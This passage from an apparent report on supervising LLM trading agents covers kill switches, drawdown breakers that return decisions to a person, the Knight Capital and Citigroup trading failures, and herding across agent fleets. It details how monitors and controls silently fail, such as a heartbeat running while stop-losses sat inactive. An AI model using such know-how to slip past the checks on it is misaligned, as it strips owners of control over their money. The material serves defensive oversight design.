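The owner can test the switch by placing a small buy order far below the market price, so that it won't fill, and then triggering the switch. The broker's records should no longer list the order as open, and the block should reject a second order.

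Some exchanges also offer a dead man's switch, which cancels a customer's orders if their software stops sending signals. Kraken's *Dead man's switch* recommends sending a signal every 15 to 20 seconds with a 60-second timeout, so orders can survive a brief network failure. Chainstack documents a similar function for Hyperliquid and warns that it can trigger only a limited number of times a day, so repeated connection failures in one day could use up the protection.

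An agent that takes a turn every five minutes can't send these signals itself. A separate program should send them, but only while the agent is finishing its turns on time and the monitor is working. Otherwise the program could keep sending them for hours after the agent has frozen.

A dead man's switch cancels open orders when the agent's connection fails, but it doesn't close positions or stop the agent from placing new orders. Kraken's version cancels all of the user's orders, including any stop order that protects a position. The switch suits an agent that leaves many buy and sell offers waiting in the market, but an agent that holds a few leveraged positions may be safer if its stop orders stay in place.

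### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US broker Knight Capital had checks, a monitoring screen and staff watching on August 1, 2012, but none stopped its software from sending millions of unwanted orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

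To prepare for a new retail trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code in its order router, which splits each customer order into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, so Power Peg remained on that server without a working counter.

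At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after the customers' orders had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded those fills, but the information didn't reach the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

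Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an internal account at the open. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

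In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, presumably because they suspected the update. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It had also moved prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

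The company then had to close these positions. It lost $440 million selling the stocks it had bought by accident (Popper, The New York Times, 2012). Knight said it had traded out of the whole position (*Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, The Global Treasurer, 2012). It later reported a loss of $461.1 million, including related costs, which matches the SEC's figure of over $460 million. To survive, it raised $400 million from investors within a week. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement.

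The following estimates show what an earlier stop might have saved, assuming that positions and losses grew at a steady rate.

| When the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the open, because someone acts on the emails | None | None |
| After 1 minute, through an automatic halt | $150 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes, when a person uses a kill switch | $740 million | $51 million |
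| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Losses in the first minutes were probably smaller than these figures, because Knight had not yet moved prices as far or activated Power Peg on the other servers. At the same steady rate, the positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second, so an automatic halt at that limit would have acted far sooner than any person could.

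Better monitoring could have prevented the loss altogether, since staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails, but someone would have had to understand what "Power Peg disabled" meant. With a kill switch, staff could have stopped the router without finding the cause. Stopping it would have interrupted customers' orders, though, and the router handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed stocks. Neither control would have removed the positions Knight already had.

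Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also checked orders before they reached the router, but the router multiplied them afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight needed controls immediately before orders entered the market. A language-model agent needs controls at the same point if the software after the model splits or retries its orders. If that software turned one purchase into fifty orders, a check on the model's decision alone would not cover them.

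### Stop and target orders

A stop order held at the exchange keeps working even if the agent crashes or makes a bad decision. *AllPath* instead checks its stop-loss rules in its own software, which runs every 15 to 60 minutes on a single home computer. A price can fall a long way between checks, and if the computer fails, the stop-loss sales don't happen.

The second DX fleet provides evidence that automatic exits also improve results. Barton and colleagues tested a bracket, a pair of orders that closes each new position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. If an agent buys ROAR at $100, the stop is at $98 and the target at $104. With five-to-one leverage, the agent loses about 10 percent of its collateral at the stop or gains about 20 percent at the target.

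In a paired comparison, the bracket improved the result by 39 basis points per position, with a margin of error from 21.3 to 56.5. About 60 percent of this gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, which improved by an average of 717 basis points. Without them, the improvement was 16.6 basis points, with a margin of error from 2.1 to 30.8.

The rest of the gain came from keeping more of the profit on ordinary positions. About 43 percent of all positions could have shown a gain of at least 3 percent within 24 hours of opening. Almost half of these closed at a loss, and only 13 percent kept at least half of the largest available gain.

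The bracket reduced the losses but didn't make the fleet profitable. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit policies, and 11 of them clearly improved on the agents' own exits. Even the best policy lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, although its margin of error included a small profit. Better exits can limit the loss on a poor purchase, but the agents still have to choose profitable trades.

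The simulator's perfect fills and late liquidations could have distorted the result in either direction. In live trading, a stop order often fills at a worse price when the market is falling quickly, but the bracket might also prevent more liquidations than it did in the simulator.

In the 48-hour period described earlier, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without these protective orders. Barton and colleagues want the software to treat the purchase and its stop order as one operation, so that an agent can't open a position without a stop. They consider this the most valuable change they identified.

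If an exchange doesn't support combined orders, the owner's software can check for the stop order immediately after the fill and close the position if it can't place one within a few seconds. The software also has to match the stop order's size to the number of shares actually filled, or the order could sell more shares than the account holds.

### A breaker that returns decisions to a person

*AllPath*'s circuit breaker reduces the agent's independence instead of halting its trading. Each night the agent reviews its trades and may propose changes to its strategies. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve these changes. For the next five weeks, the software applied them automatically if they passed its checks.

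The breaker limits this second arrangement. If the account falls by more than a set percentage from its highest value, new changes need the operator's approval again. Trading continues under the existing rules, so a stop-loss can still trigger a sale. The breaker stays tripped until the operator resets it, even if the account recovers, so that one lucky day doesn't let the agent make changes without approval again.

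The breaker never tripped, so its behavior in a real drawdown is untested. An owner with a similar design can test it in paper trading by temporarily setting the limit below the current drawdown. The test should confirm that changes wait for approval, that stop-losses still work, and that restarting the software doesn't reset the breaker.

A drawdown breaker also doesn't react to changes that haven't yet cost much money. During the five weeks, the software automatically applied 56 changes, which added 19 trading rules. The operator removed 11 of these rules, typically about eight days after the agent had added them. Some removals may have been ordinary reorganisation, but the breaker would not have prompted a review of any of the 11 rules.

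Human approval was slower but led to some rejections. In the first period, the operator rejected two of six proposed changes, both of which had passed every automatic check, because he disagreed with the agent's assessment of the market for chip stocks. His decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, which is acceptable for a change to a strategy but not for an urgent sale.

### Restarting the agent

A restart can create a new fault, as it did with Lobstar Wilde, which restarted without a record of how many tokens it owned. The owner should therefore keep the agent blocked and save the logs before changing anything. The owner should then get the cash, positions, open orders and recent fills from the broker or blockchain and correct the agent's notes to match. If the records still disagree, for instance because an order is waiting to fill, the agent isn't ready to trade.

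Next, the owner looks for the cause in the log, which shows what the agent read and did before the halt. The detector may also show roughly when the agent's behaviour changed. The owner can then replay the faulty turn several times with the proposed fix.

The repair should cover similar faults as well as the one that caused the halt. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight added a check for that test data and changed the system involved, but didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response after the much larger loss ten months later.

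Restoring an older version isn't automatically safe either, as Knight discovered when it removed its new code. An agent restored to last week's prompt still has this week's notes and may be running a newer model. The owner should test that combination before using it and confirm that every computer runs the same version.

An agent that is working properly can still reach its drawdown limit through bad luck. If the records match and the tests show normal behaviour, the owner can restart the agent without a repair, but should note that the cause is unknown. If the agent was halted for a trade outside its mandate, the owner needs an explanation other than bad luck.

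Before a restarted agent places its first new order, the owner should check that every position has its stop order and that the trading rules are active. In *AllPath*, some rules can fire only once, and a person then has to reactivate them. If the owner overlooks this, the agent could be able to buy but lack the rule that triggers sales.

The agent should then resume at a reduced size, with approval required for its first few orders. If the earlier fault that cost 5 basis points per trade comes back, 40 trades a day at a quarter of the normal size would lose 0.05 percent of the account a day instead of 0.2 percent. The detector that compares fills with quotes needs about 99 trades to raise an alert, by which time the owner would have lost roughly 0.12 percent of the account.

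If nothing goes wrong over that many trades, the owner can raise the size to half and later to the full amount. Some faults, such as bad fills in a thin market, may appear only with larger orders, so the owner should watch just as closely after each increase.

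## Keeping alerts, people and the monitor itself working

All these controls depend on a monitor that stays running and on people who act on its alerts. Either can fail while the agent keeps trading. In the *AllPath* deployment, the operator found several serious faults only by reading the screens and the journal. At Citigroup in 2022, the monitoring software raised hundreds of correct alerts, but the staff who received them didn't act.

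### An agent that revised its own rules

AllPath traded US shares and options in a simulated account. In a nightly review, it used the language model Claude Opus 5 to propose changes to its own strategies. Each strategy was a text file with the reason for holding a stock and the rules for buying and selling it. The model could read market data and the trading journal but had no tool for placing orders or approving its own proposals.

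Code checked every proposal before it took effect. The code rejected a proposal if the strategy file had been edited since the model read it, if the version number didn't go up, or if the proposal altered anything except the reasons and the rules. These checks didn't test whether a new rule was a good idea.

The operator ran the system first with human approval of these changes and then without it.

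| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | August 11 to 27 | August 27 to October 2 |
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Refused by code | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | None, because the changes applied automatically |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours, from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About 2 minutes |

Both rejected proposals, one for the chipmaker TSMC and one for Nvidia, came after chip stocks had risen. The agent's rules for buying after a fall could no longer trigger, so it proposed buying closer to the current price. The operator believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for the next fall. *AllPath* doesn't report returns, so it is unclear whether the rejections helped.

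Six proposals are also too few to estimate how often a person would object. With two rejections out of six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

The 56 automatic changes in the second period affected 20 strategies. The agent didn't consistently loosen its own limits. It moved four stop-losses closer to the market and five further away.

The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, but four of these removals were a single decision. On August 31 the agent gave four strategies the same rule for selling options, and on September 8 the operator removed it from all four.

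The median delay of eight days before a removal matters more than the number of removals. Without an approval step, a doubtful rule was live until the operator removed it, whereas a rule awaiting approval had no effect. With checks every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, a rule that stayed live for eight days had dozens of chances to trigger a trade.

The operator still had to approve changes proposed during his own chats with the agent. In the second period he approved 53 of these 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The low rejection rate is unsurprising because he took part in the conversations that produced the proposals.

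### Faults that passed every check

AllPath's catalogue lists 20 faults and design problems. A reviewer who deliberately attacked new code found 13 of them before release, and six appeared while the system was running.

In the most instructive case, four strategies were left in draft mode for days. Their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen looked normal. No code check failed, because "draft" was a valid status and the software correctly ignored drafts.

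The operator noticed the problem himself. The developers then added a "not monitored" label and the time of the last check to the screens, but these reveal the fault only if someone looks. An automatic alert for any position without an active stop-loss would have been safer.

The nonexistent orders that the journal listed as "submitted" were option orders that the software had sent while the market was closed. They used up five one-time rules, which a person had to reactivate before the rules could protect or open a position. The developers made the software treat a reply without an order number as an error. They also concluded that it should check conditions such as market hours before sending a scheduled order.

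This evidence comes from one system over seven and a half weeks. The operator is the study's first author, so he was assessing his own decisions. He wrote down his reasons for the two rejections only in September. The account was simulated, so no money was at risk, and the market changed between the two periods. *AllPath* therefore makes no claim that either arrangement is safer, but it establishes that such faults occur and that valid code checks can miss them.

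### Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022

Citigroup had far more staff and several layers of monitoring, yet the trader who made the error was the one who discovered it. Detailed accounts appear in the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

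The trader, in London, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the bank's risk, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. At about $7,684 per unit, this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader checked the value in only one field on the screen. That field relied on a data feed that was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price. The result was −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct value.

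| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the bank's internal orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:56 | The trader sees a window with 711 warnings and overrides all those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The monitoring system raises 284 alerts about orders above $25 million |
| 09:07 | The trader checks the bank's positions and notices something is wrong |
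| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the remaining orders after several attempts |
| 09:31 | Another monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About 13:30 | That team follows up, having had no reply |

Only 18 of the 711 warnings were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override them all without reading the rest. Orders began to execute within about 40 seconds of the window appearing. Reading every warning at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

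The most useful warning was about the total value of the basket, which had a limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. If software can't calculate a value that a limit depends on, it should block the order until it can.

Fixed limits that the trader couldn't override stopped $248 billion of the orders. The trader then confirmed the remaining $196 billion in a second window, which did display the total. Further controls blocked or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

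The FCA fined the company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total was £61.6 million after a 30 percent reduction for settling. EU regulators followed up on the crash by reviewing firms' pre-trade checks, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*.

### Why nobody acted on the alerts

The covering desk normally handled orders from outside clients. While the 284 alerts waited in the monitoring system, the desk's staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market. They also phoned the bank's other trading desks and checked the news to find out why prices were falling. According to the PRA, the monitoring system showed that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader.

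At a steady pace, the sales would have amounted to about $100 million a minute, and a call to the trader that stopped them by 09:00 could have prevented roughly three quarters of them. The actual share might have been smaller, because other controls were suspending orders and probably slowed the later sales.

The team that sent the email at 09:31 saw only a small part of the error because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team also relied on email and waited four hours before following up.

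Somebody was nominally responsible for each of these alerts, but the usual monitoring desk was understaffed and had had a vacancy for a year, the desk covering for it had other work, and nobody had a deadline for responding. Assigning an alert to a desk works only if someone there has the time and the duty to act on it.

There had been signs of alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because most turn out not to matter. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning window and missed a real problem. The trader said these windows appeared often because of trouble with market data and price limits. An internal audit that August had found that managers in the region didn't monitor which warnings traders overrode.

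Better alerts would have reduced the damage, but a fixed limit on the basket's total value would have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. A trading agent may override a warning just as the trader did, so the owner should use fixed limits for anything the agent must never do and keep alerts for cases that need judgement.

### Checking that the monitor is running

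The monitor should send a heartbeat to a service on another computer, and that service should alert a person when the heartbeat stops. AllPath's single home computer could not have reported its own failure. If the monitor sent one heartbeat a minute and the service raised an alert after three were missed, the owner would learn of a crash within about four minutes.

A heartbeat proves only that a program is running. AllPath's program was running while it ignored four strategies. The monitor should therefore send the heartbeat only after it has finished a full round of checks, and include what it checked:

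coverage = positions with an active stop-loss and working detectors / positions at the broker

The list of positions has to come from the broker. Using the monitor's own list of active strategies instead would have left the four drafts out of both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage would still have been 100 percent. Any coverage below 100 percent should raise an alert.

Alerts can also fail to reach the person. In one of AllPath's faults, a Gmail password stopped working because the pasted text contained an invisible character. A daily test message that the owner must acknowledge would reveal such a fault within a day.

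### Comparing records with the broker

Software should compare the agent's records with the broker's after every fill and at regular intervals, perhaps every five minutes. It needs to compare order numbers as well as positions. In AllPath's case, the journal listed five orders and the broker had none. Comparing positions alone would have missed this, because the nonexistent orders never changed the account.

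Some differences appear only because an order filled while the software was fetching the records. The software can block new orders at once, wait 30 seconds and compare again. If the difference remains, the agent should stay halted until a person has explained it.

A fuller comparison is needed at the end of the trading day, covering cash, fees and every fill. It can catch small errors that cancel out in the position, such as a purchase and a sale of the same size that are both missing from the agent's log.

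Large firms don't always compare their trading records with those of the exchanges in real time. The PRA found that in October 2020, Citigroup's compliance staff had listed the lack of such a comparison as an open problem on the desk that later made the error.

### Planting faults on purpose

AllPath's code checks rejected none of the proposals that reached them. That could mean that all the proposals were valid or that the checks didn't work. The owner can test the checks by submitting a proposal that they should reject.

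Citigroup learned from an exchange that one of its controls was broken. In January 2021, the bank switched off a redundant check, and a software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Four months later, its software began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The bank's monitoring teams saw no alert because the disabled control was supposed to raise it.

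A weekly test would have revealed the disabled control within seven days. The table suggests faults that the owner of a trading agent can plant for such a test.

| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A broker reply without an order number | The software records an error and doesn't count the order as sent |
| A log entry for 8 shares when the broker reports 5 | The agent halts and a person receives an alert |
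| A price feed that stops updating | The software blocks the next order |
| A position whose strategy is still a draft | Coverage falls below 100 percent and raises an alert |
| A stopped monitor | The separate service sends an alert within about four minutes |
| Replayed fills with slippage one standard deviation above normal | The cumulative sum raises an alert after about ten days of data, on average |

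The owner should plant these faults in a paper-trading account that uses the same monitor, or in copies of old logs. Afterwards, the owner should label them as tests in the log so that they don't become part of the baseline. Real alerts must still reach someone during a test.

Each test should run from the original fault to the person's response. Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, and the PRA criticised it for never following a trade through all of them. A test of the whole path would show whether an alert was raised correctly but then filtered out, or reached a desk where nobody was watching. Someone other than the staff on duty should choose the time of the test, so that it tests the people as well.

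Passing a few tests is weak evidence that the monitor works. If it catches all of 20 planted faults, it could still miss up to 14 percent of similar faults (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95 percent confidence). After 60 successes, the upper limit is about 5 percent. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. For example, AllPath's developers could have tested for live strategies stuck in draft only if they had already thought of that fault.

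### Owners, deadlines and cover

Every type of alert needs a named person who must respond to it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that some had not documented who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls. At some firms, a few employees had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

The deadline for a response depends on how quickly the fault can lose money:

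longest response time = acceptable further loss / expected loss per hour

A fault that costs a $100,000 account 0.2 percent a day loses $200 a day. If the owner can accept losing another $100, the person on duty has half a trading day to respond. A highly leveraged position can lose that much in minutes, so software has to act first and notify the person afterwards.

The plan should also state what happens when the deadline passes. These are examples for a small firm:

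| Alert | Who responds | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat stops | Technician on duty | 5 minutes | The agent may only reduce its positions |
| Records don't match the broker's | Operations manager | 30 minutes | The agent, already halted, stays halted |
| Sudden rise in rejected orders | Trader responsible for the agent | 1 hour | The agent may only reduce its positions |
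| Gradual worsening of fills | Trader responsible for the agent | 1 working day | New orders are half the usual size |

The automatic response in the last column protects the account if an email goes unread, as Citigroup's did for four hours.

Crypto markets never close, so a firm that wants one person on duty at all times needs at least 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. A smaller firm or an individual can instead restrict the agent whenever nobody is available, for example by lowering its maximum leverage overnight or allowing it only to reduce positions. Even with US shares, AllPath's operator once took 80.7 hours to decide on a proposal because of a weekend.

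Holiday cover needs the same care. Eight minutes before the error, Citigroup's monitoring desk handed over its duties to people who didn't normally watch suspensions of internal orders. In a good handover, the replacement would receive a test alert, find the agent it came from and confirm that they could use the kill switch. The person leaving would stay on duty until the replacement had done all three.

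Each threshold also needs an owner. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 5 percent since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised this limit to 15 percent in response to the volatile pandemic market. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, and on the day of the error the control suspended only 8 orders. A temporary change should have an expiry date, after which the old value returns unless someone approves an extension.

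The log should record every such change and who made it. The PRA found that traders in another part of the business changed the maximum size in their quoting system 985 times in about a year without the required approval. The traders didn't know they needed approval.

### Keeping a log of dismissed alerts

When someone dismisses an alert, the software should record the person's name, the reason, and how long the alert was open, and later add what happened to the position. Very short times are a sign of alert fatigue. At Citigroup, the trader got through the 711 warnings at a rate of at least 18 a second.

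The owner can use the log to reduce the number of alerts. If people dismiss nearly every alert of one type and nothing bad follows, its threshold is probably too strict or its data feed is faulty. Alerts with the same cause should appear as a single message that lists the largest amount of money first. Citigroup's 711 warnings could have been one line showing a basket worth $444 billion against a limit of $100 million. After an earlier error in 2018, the bank had found that its monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size.

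Someone other than the person who dismissed the alerts should recheck a random sample of them. The FCA saw some firms do this with closed market-abuse alerts and listed it as good practice. If one dismissal in 20 is a mistake, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance. A small firm can recheck 59 alerts over several months.

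The sample should also include alerts that software filtered out before anyone saw them. A log of only human decisions would have omitted the 226 alerts filtered this way at Citigroup.

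## Watching many agents at once

A hundred agents can crash a market even if each one passes every check. Suppose each holds 500 units of a crypto token that trades in a pool of 100,000 tokens and $100,000. One agent that sells its 500 tokens receives $497.51 before fees, half a percent less than their quoted value. If all 100 sell within a few minutes and nobody buys, the last one receives about $223, and the price ends 56 percent lower. No order was worth more than $500, and each agent sold only once, so a monitor that compares each agent with its own baseline would detect nothing unusual.

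Agents can act alike because they use the same model, read the same prices and headlines, or work from the same prompt template. The owner of one agent can't see the others, but a broker or platform can see all its own customers' agents. An exchange receives orders from many brokers, though it may not know which came from an agent.

### Half a fleet in one token

The best evidence comes from the first DX fleet, whose real-money agents all used one model to trade 12 memecoins. Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour on March 1. The fleet averaged about 600 blockchain actions an hour across all tokens. At the peak, agents bought FEET 441 times in one minute. Each agent took a turn every five minutes, so about 690 would normally act in any given minute, which means nearly two thirds of them were buying FEET.

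The agents also sold together. In one episode, they made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes.

That count is hard to interpret. Twenty-one days contain only 3,024 separate ten-minute periods, so the researchers must have counted overlapping periods or looked at each token separately. If half the fleet's actions were sales, the agents made about 50 sales every ten minutes. Ten sellers would then be routine across the whole market, but uncommon for a single token, which would average about four sales. A platform should compare such counts with what the same number of independent agents would produce.

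Portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two agents' holdings rose from 0.304 to 0.473, on a scale from 0 (no tokens in common) to 1 (the same tokens). The market's rules may explain much of this rise, since they periodically removed the weakest token and left agents with fewer to choose from. In an invented example where every agent picks five tokens at random, the average overlap would be 0.28 with 12 tokens available and 0.47 with eight, so overlap can rise this much without any agent following another. The rush into FEET is stronger evidence of herding.

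### When the display causes the crowding

A platform can cause crowding through the list of assets it shows to agents. In the second DX fleet, agents strongly favoured the nine assets listed in their prompt. They opened 290 positions in the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, and 160 in the fourth-biggest, which was not. After allowing for the general trend across ranks, Barton and colleagues estimate that being listed made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06.

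Agents favoured the listed assets whatever their strategy type or prompt template, so the owners' different instructions didn't prevent the crowding. At the fleet's average rate, about 52 of every 1,000 new positions would be in each listed asset and about 6 in each of the roughly 90 others.

In a live market, a list of gainers could also reinforce itself. Agents buy a listed asset, their purchases raise its price, and the higher price keeps it on the list for the next agents. The second DX fleet can't show whether this happens, because most of its trades were simulated and didn't affect prices.

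### Safeguards that trigger together

A stop order that protects one account can worsen a crash when many accounts place similar ones. Suppose 100 agents buy ROAR at prices between $99 and $101, and each places a stop 2 percent below its purchase price, as in the bracket that improved results in the second DX fleet. All 100 stops lie between $97.02 and $98.98, so a fall to $97 triggers every one, and the sales may push the price down further.

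Agents with five-to-one leverage and no stop orders have the same problem at a lower price. Under the collateral rule in the earlier ROAR example, the exchange would liquidate all their positions between $83.37 and $85.05. Each owner is still better off with a stop order, so the platform has to watch for the cluster.

### Signals for the whole group

| Signal | What to calculate | What a sudden rise may mean |
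|---|---|---|
| Portfolio overlap | Average overlap between pairs of agents | More agents would sell the same assets in a crisis |
| One-sidedness | Share of orders, and of money, on the same side | Agents are reacting alike to news or a prompt |
| Simultaneous orders | Number of agents trading one asset in the same direction within ten minutes | A rush has started |
| Model and prompt concentration | Share of agents, and of recent buyers, using each version | A model or prompt is causing the rush |
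| Clustered exits | Total size of stops and liquidations within each price range | A small fall could trigger many sales |

Three small portfolios show how to measure overlap.

| | ROAR | Bitcoin | Ether | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Agent B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Agent C | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |

The measure in the DX study, called the Jaccard index, is

overlap = number of assets both agents hold / number of assets either agent holds

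Agents A and B share two of three assets, which gives 0.67. A and C share two of four (0.50), and B and C share one of four (0.25). The average is 0.47, about the same as in the first DX fleet at the end of its run.

This measure ignores how much of each asset an agent holds. A and C have two assets in common, but C keeps most of its money in gold. A second measure adds up the smaller of the two agents' percentages for each asset. It gives 60 percent for A and B, 20 percent for A and C, and 10 percent for B and C, an average of 30 percent. This version is better for a platform that wants to know how much money would leave an asset at once. A fleet of 3,454 agents has almost 6 million pairs, so it may be better for the software to check a random sample of them during the day.

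A monitor that checks whether agents are mostly betting in the same direction needs a baseline from the fleet itself. In the second DX fleet, about 78 percent of new positions were bets on rising prices, compared with about 60 percent among a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. A monitor that treated an even split as normal would raise alerts constantly. With a baseline of 78 percent and 100 independent positions, the upper three-sigma limit is about 90 bets on rising prices. Positions in the same market aren't independent, so the platform should set the limit from the fleet's history. Even the usual 78 percent is risky, because a general fall in prices would hurt most of these agents at once.

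When several agents place orders at the same time, a broker can compare them with its other customers. If those customers are buying ROAR as quickly as the agents are, the cause is probably news. If only the agents are buying, the broker should look for a model, prompt or list that the agents share.

Concentration is easy to calculate if the platform records which model each agent uses. On July 22, 86 of the 91 active agents in the second DX fleet used qwen3.7-plus. Squaring each model's share of the fleet and adding the results gives about 0.89, and 1/0.89 is 1.1, so the fleet was barely more varied than one with a single model. The same records help explain a rush of buying. If 60 percent of all agents use a certain model but 95 of the last 100 buyers of ROAR do, the model or something specific to its users is a likely cause.

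Brokers may lack these records when the agent runs in the customer's own AI software. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. To monitor agents as a group, firms would also need to know which versions of the model and prompt each agent used.

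### What a platform can do

The simplest measure is to stagger the agents' turns. Agents in the second DX fleet could run every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or four hours. If 100 agents were split evenly among these schedules and all the schedules started on the hour, all 100 would act in the same minute every four hours. If the platform spread their starting times evenly, only about three would act in any minute. Staggering gives other traders time to respond to each order, but it doesn't reduce the agents' total trading. The rush into FEET continued for much longer than the five minutes between turns.

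A platform could also show each agent a different selection of the 30 biggest gainers, or show more assets in a random order. Barton and colleagues recommend testing different displays against each other, and they estimate that steering the agents' choices elsewhere would cost between nothing and $17,000, depending on the assumptions. The platform should measure crowding as well as profit in such tests.

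Limits on combined exposure address the danger more directly. In the pool from the first example, selling n tokens at once costs a fraction n/(100,000 + n) of their quoted value. To keep that cost below 10 percent, the agents together may hold at most 11,111 tokens, but the 100 agents held 50,000. As holdings approach the limit, the software could shrink all new purchases by the same percentage while still allowing sales. The limit has to apply while agents are still buying, because blocking sales once many agents hold the token would trap owners in losing positions.

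Such a limit can stop a customer's order because of what other customers have bought. The platform should explain this in advance, particularly to customers whose strategies depend on a purchase and a hedge going through together.

The platform should release new models and prompt templates to a small share of agents first, perhaps 5 percent. If their trades become more alike, the platform can pause that group without stopping the other agents. It can also place default stops at slightly different distances, such as 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so that they don't all trigger at once.

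### Whether varied agents would spread their trades

Agents with different models and instructions might offset each other. An agent that buys after a fall can trade with one that sells after a fall, and the price may then move less than it would have without them. In the first DX fleet, 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute windows with both buys and sells, even though every agent used the same model. This is weak evidence of balance, because the fleet made about 50 trades in an average window, and a window with 49 buys and one sell would presumably count.

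A model's randomness also spreads trades across different assets. The two Qwen models usually changed their choice when Barton and colleagues repeated a situation, so agents using them would often buy different assets even with identical prompts. An owner may prefer a more consistent model, such as Claude Fable 5, because its behaviour is easier to check, but if every agent in a fleet used it, more of them could make the same trades.

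Giving agents different instructions may not stop them from acting alike. The agents that rushed into FEET followed strategies written by many different owners. Different models can also react alike. In Wang's backtests, all five of the actively trading models favoured stocks with good news, and all three models Wang and Saxena tested sold everything after one fake headline. Realtid's Swedish article *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* cites research in which AI models that designed strategies tended to pick a few expensive, widely covered companies.

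How much variety helps depends on how closely the models' results move together. By the same formula as for positions opened on the same day, n equally volatile agents with an average correlation of r diversify risk only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent agents. With 1,000 agents on one model and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.3. Now suppose the agents are split equally among five models, with a correlation of 0.3 within each model and 0.1 between models. The average correlation falls to 0.14, and the result is 7.1. Variety has more than halved the variance of the group's average return, but 1,000 agents still diversify the risk about as well as seven independent ones. The correlations are invented, and a real platform would have to measure them. They can also rise in a crisis, when variety matters most.

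People also crowd into the same trades. Realtid compares the danger to the "quant crash" of August 2007, when computer-driven funds with apparently independent strategies lost money together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that use borrowed money for similar trades in government bonds, and says they probably contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields by reducing their positions. The effect of agents on market stability therefore depends on whether they crowd more than the traders they replace.

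Neither DX fleet can be used to answer that question, because each ran almost entirely on one model. A platform could learn more by randomly assigning several models to its agents, then comparing the overlap between agents on the same model with the overlap between agents on different models.

### The Bank of England and a market-wide off switch

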